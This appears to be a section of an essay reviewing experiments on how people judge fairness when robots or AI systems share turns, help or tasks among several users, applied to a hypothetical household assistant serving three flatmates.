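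The experiment compared fairly mild inequalities. After 30 turns, the uncertainty term in the formula is 1.17 for a player who has had ten and 0.82 for one who has had twenty. Scaled scores ran roughly from 0 to 1, so the player with twenty turns would need an average about a third of a point higher to get the next unreserved turn. The algorithm therefore kept giving turns to weaker players, and under the 33 per cent guarantee the two players' shares were close to equal. A household that used this method every evening for a month would also see little favouritism at first.

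### One player gets nine turns in ten

A later experiment tested a much larger inequality. In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022) had 116 pairs of strangers play Tetris together for at least five minutes. In some pairs, each player got half the blocks. In the others, one randomly chosen player got 90 per cent. The researchers told some pairs that a person was assigning the blocks and others that an AI system was, but the same kind of program always assigned them.

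| | Got 10 per cent | Got 50 per cent | Got 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share they thought they had, per cent | 23.5 | 55 | 70.2 |
| Fairness of the distribution, 1 to 5 | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Fairness of the procedure, 1 to 5 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to the other player, 1 to 7 | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to whoever assigned the blocks, 1 to 7 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |

Players who received few blocks felt less close to their partner, although the partner did not control how the blocks were shared. If the same happens in a household, a robot that favours Ben could harm Chloe's relationship with him as well as her trust in the robot. The effect may be weaker between people who know each other, since these players were strangers who met for one short game.

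Players indicated closeness by choosing between pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. A university article, *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm* (Fleischman, 2023), reports that players with fewer turns found their partners less likable. That overstates the result, because separate ratings of the partner's friendliness did not clearly differ.

People rated fairness about the same whether they believed a human or an AI was in charge. The study also reports that this belief affected how dominant the favoured players considered their partners, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

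Both groups in the unequal pairs underestimated the inequality. People with 10 per cent of the blocks thought they had nearly 25 per cent, and people with 90 per cent thought they had about 70 per cent. Flatmates who rely on memory might make similar mistakes, which is a reason for the assistant to show them its record. The record might not please them, since Chloe might find that she had received even less than she thought.

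Unequal pairs scored 896 points on average, compared with 548 for equal pairs. In the earlier study, unequal turns brought no advantage. Claure's explanation, quoted by Fleischman, is that a strong player with most of the blocks helps the team, and that anyone who gets 90 per cent of them improves with practice. The size of the advantage is uncertain. When players believed an AI was in charge, the estimated advantage was 194 points with a standard error of 175, which is too imprecise to establish an effect, although the paper marks it as highly significant.

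### Favouritism early or late

In both Tetris studies, people gave their ratings only after the game. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) also asked 40 people about particular moments in the game. Each participant played Space Invaders, a shooting game, against a robot called Shutter and received a dollar for each game they won. A small humanoid robot called Nao could shoot enemies on either player's side, which added to that player's score.

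Each participant played three two-minute games. In the first, Nao divided its help equally by changing sides after every ten enemies. In the other two, it helped only one player for a minute and divided its help equally for the other minute. The one-sided minute came first in one game and last in the other. Nao favoured the participant in half the sessions and favoured Shutter in the rest.

After each game, participants watched a recording that stopped three times. At each stop they rated, from 1 to 5, how fair Nao's support for them had been up to that point. They also rated the whole game. The table also shows roughly how many seconds Nao had helped the favoured player and the other player.

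| | One-sided minute first | One-sided minute last |
|---|---|---|
| Help after one minute | 60 and 0 | 30 and 30 |
| Help after two minutes | 90 and 30 | 90 and 30 |
| Rating near the start | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Rating after one minute | 1.92 | 3.28 |
| Rating near the end | 2.22 | 1.82 |
| Rating of the whole game | 1.60 | 1.63 |

Participants rated the equal game 3.48 as a whole. The two unequal games got almost the same overall rating as each other, although the researchers had expected late favouritism to hurt the rating more than early favouritism, because people tend to remember recent events best. This fits a running total better than a record that fades, since both games ended with the same total amounts of help. But participants had just watched the whole game again and had little chance to forget the first minute, so the result doesn't show how people would weigh unfair treatment one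 month against fair treatment the next.

The equal game also always came first, so its higher rating may be partly due to its place in the session or to the later games looking worse by contrast.

Participants whom Nao favoured rated its fairness only slightly higher than those who saw it favour Shutter (2.45 compared with 1.96, averaged over all three games), and the difference could be due to chance. In the Tetris study, by contrast, people with 90 per cent of the blocks considered the distribution about as fair as people with half did. The results may differ because Tetris players shared a team score, while unequal help in Space Invaders undermined a contest.

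Participants explained the robot's behaviour differently depending on whom it had favoured. About 23 per cent of the explanations mentioned bias when Nao had favoured Shutter, but only 11 per cent did when it had favoured the participant. Favoured participants more often thought Nao had responded to the state of the game. Ben may likewise believe the assistant has good reasons for serving him more, while Chloe sees the same decisions as favouritism.

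### Why equal treatment is not repayment

When Nao returned to equal help after a one-sided first minute, the average rating rose from 1.92 to 2.22. The final rating did not differ significantly from the ratings near the start or after one minute. The study therefore found no clear recovery, but it was too small to rule out a partial one.

The Nao experiment did not test compensation. The neglected player was 60 seconds behind after the first minute and still 60 seconds behind at the end, just as even splits never closed the gap between two lecturers who had taught different numbers of courses. To compensate the neglected player, Nao would have had to help only that player in the second minute, giving each player 60 seconds.

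A direct test could begin with the same one-sided minute and then compare equal help with reversed help. Both players would need to rate the game's fairness, because the robot ignores Ben while it makes up for Chloe's lost help. If both rated the reversed game fair, that would support judging fairness by each person's total over the whole series. If both rated it unfair throughout, they would seem to object to inequality at each moment, even when it cancels out. The rival should also be a person, since nobody knows whether participants thought Shutter deserved anything.

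*Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Claure, 2024) lists robots that recognise and correct disparities as an aim for future work. Until researchers test such robots, the case for compensating weights rests on theorems, simulations and the assumption that people accept later gains as making up for earlier losses.

### Explanations, visible shares and a say in the result

If the assistant favours Chloe for a week to make up for her past losses, Ana and Ben may see only the favouritism. There is only weak evidence that explaining the decision to them would help, although it seems the obvious thing to do.

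Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, had a simulated robot assign cookie-decorating tasks to two people over eight rounds. One of the two was a program that the participants believed was a person. An "efficient" robot assigned tasks by speed alone. A "fair" robot tried to equalise the two workers' totals, after weighting each task by how well a person did it and how much they liked it. The researchers' model predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7 for the fair robot, but the six participants gave it an average of 3.33, compared with 2.67 for the efficient robot. Participants who decorated faster than their partner wanted to do more of the work they were best at, and the fair robot kept them from doing so.

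For a second test with seven new participants, the researchers replaced the fair robot's rule with one based on equity, the idea that people's rewards should be in proportion to what they contribute. It compares

enjoyment of the assigned tasks ÷ total skill

for the two workers and tries to make the ratios equal, while still giving more weight to speed. If Ana's skill scores add up to 1.2 and Ben's to 0.8, equal ratios would give her one and a half times as much enjoyment as him. The researchers also told participants what each robot took into account.

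The new robot was rated 5.00. The efficient robot's rating rose from 2.67 to 4.86, although its rule had not changed. The explanation may have caused this rise, but so may the new participants and the different teammates the program imitated, and the two studies cannot separate these causes. With six people in one study and seven in the other, the researchers did no statistical tests.

A larger experiment suggests that what people know about others affects whether they accept their own share. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, asked 150 people to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. People were more likely to find their share acceptable when they could see what each of the others had received, but less likely when they could also see how much the others valued the shares.

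These were one-off divisions of imaginary treasure, so they are only indirect evidence about a record of service. They suggest that the assistant could safely show who got which evenings, but should be more careful about publishing its estimates of how much each person enjoyed them. Those estimates are also the figures people are most likely to dispute.

Hosseini and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of people using an online tool for dividing things. Letting users change the proposed division made it seem significantly fairer, but explaining the procedure and the result did not. A household assistant could similarly propose next week's schedule on Sunday and let the flatmates agree on changes.

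### Weighing people's reasons

Another approach lets people influence a decision through the reasons they give. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) designed a robot for a clinic where an older patient takes tests of balance and movement. If a test goes wrong, the patient and caregiver may disagree about whether to repeat it. The robot treats each person's reasons, and its own observations, as arguments for or against each option.

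Every option and argument starts with a score between 0 and 1, here 0.5. To find an option's final strength, the robot adds up the strengths of the arguments for it and subtracts those of the arguments against it. If the result is E and the starting score is b, the final strength is

b + (1 − b) × E²/(1 + E²) when E is positive, and
b − b × E²/(1 + E²) otherwise.

In one of the researchers' examples, the robot changes its decision as follows:

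1. The caregiver gives two reasons to repeat the test, and the patient gives one reason not to. Each has a strength of 0.5, so E is 0.5 for repeating and −0.5 for not repeating.
2. The final strengths are 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot plans to repeat the test.
3. The patient then loses balance. This observation supports the argument that there is a risk of falling and raises that argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.6.
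4. With the new argument against repeating, E for that option falls to −0.1. The strengths are now 0.495 and 0.505, so the robot decides not to repeat the test.

The method can trace a decision to particular reasons. When every argument in the main scenario was active, the risk of falling had the largest effect, adding 0.15 to the strength of not repeating. The robot does not yet turn such figures into explanations for users. The researchers tested the method by calculation, not with people.

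The designer's choice of arguments can matter as much as the users' preferences. The researchers calculated the result for all 262,144 combinations of arguments in the case where the caregiver wants to repeat the test. The robot declined to repeat it in 83 per cent of them, compared with just under 50 per cent without the arguments about falling. A bias toward safety is sensible in a clinic, but a household would have to agree on any similar bias in its own assistant.

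The method is unsuitable for a shared flat as it stands because adding an argument for an option always strengthens that option. Ben can turn a tie over the heating into a 0.6 to 0.4 win by thinking of a second reason. This would favour articulate and persistent people, as complaint-based rules do. Civit and colleagues suggest that a future version might detect attempts at manipulation.

The method also keeps no record of who lost before. If each flatmate offers one reason for a preferred film, the thriller beats the documentary by 0.6 to 0.4 every evening. But the robot can treat its own observations as arguments, so a household could add the argument "Chloe has lost often lately". If this argument had a strength above 0.5, the documentary would win. If its strength rose each time Chloe lost and fell each time she won, it would work much like a compensating weight, and the robot could give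 it as the reason for the decision.

### Which standard people's judgments follow

The treasure experiment gives the clearest comparison of formal standards, and its results depended on what participants were asked. Hosseini and colleagues asked some whether their share was acceptable and others whether they wanted to swap with another pirate.

Answers to the first question depended mainly on how much of the total value a person had received. Acceptance was low for shares just below the maximin share and much higher for shares above it. The maximin share is the value you could guarantee yourself by dividing the treasure into four piles and receiving the least valuable one. Above that level, when people saw only their own share, even half of the total value was not significantly more acceptable than a little less than a quarter.

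Envy, measured as how much a person would gain from the most attractive swap, best predicted answers to the second question. People were significantly more willing to keep their share when they had no reason to envy anyone than when the share only met a weaker standard, such as EF1 or a fair quarter of the total value. When participants could see how much the other pirate would lose in a swap, they less often made swaps that benefited themselves but hurt that pirate.

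A concern for equal counts explains some of the other findings, but not all. In Space Invaders, people rated equal help as much fairer than unequal help, and gave the same overall ratings when the final totals were the same. In Tetris, players with 90 per cent of the blocks did not rate the distribution as less fair than players with half did. A strict concern for equal counts would have lowered their ratings. Envy explains this result better, because only the player with fewer blocks has a reason to envy the other.

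There is less evidence that people want equal satisfaction when their own interests are involved. The robot meant to balance skill and enjoyment did not impress the faster decorators, although that study had only six participants. People who decide for others seem to take a different view. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked participants to choose two or three drinks in a row for two guests, and most choices were best explained by maximin applied to each guest's total.

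Ana might therefore recommend a documentary when choosing for Ben and Chloe, yet feel unfairly treated when the assistant passes over her thriller for the same reason. The household could agree on its rule before anyone knows who will need compensation. Later, the assistant should ask people whether they would prefer someone else's share as well as whether they are satisfied with their own, since Ben may find his three evenings acceptable and still prefer Ana's.
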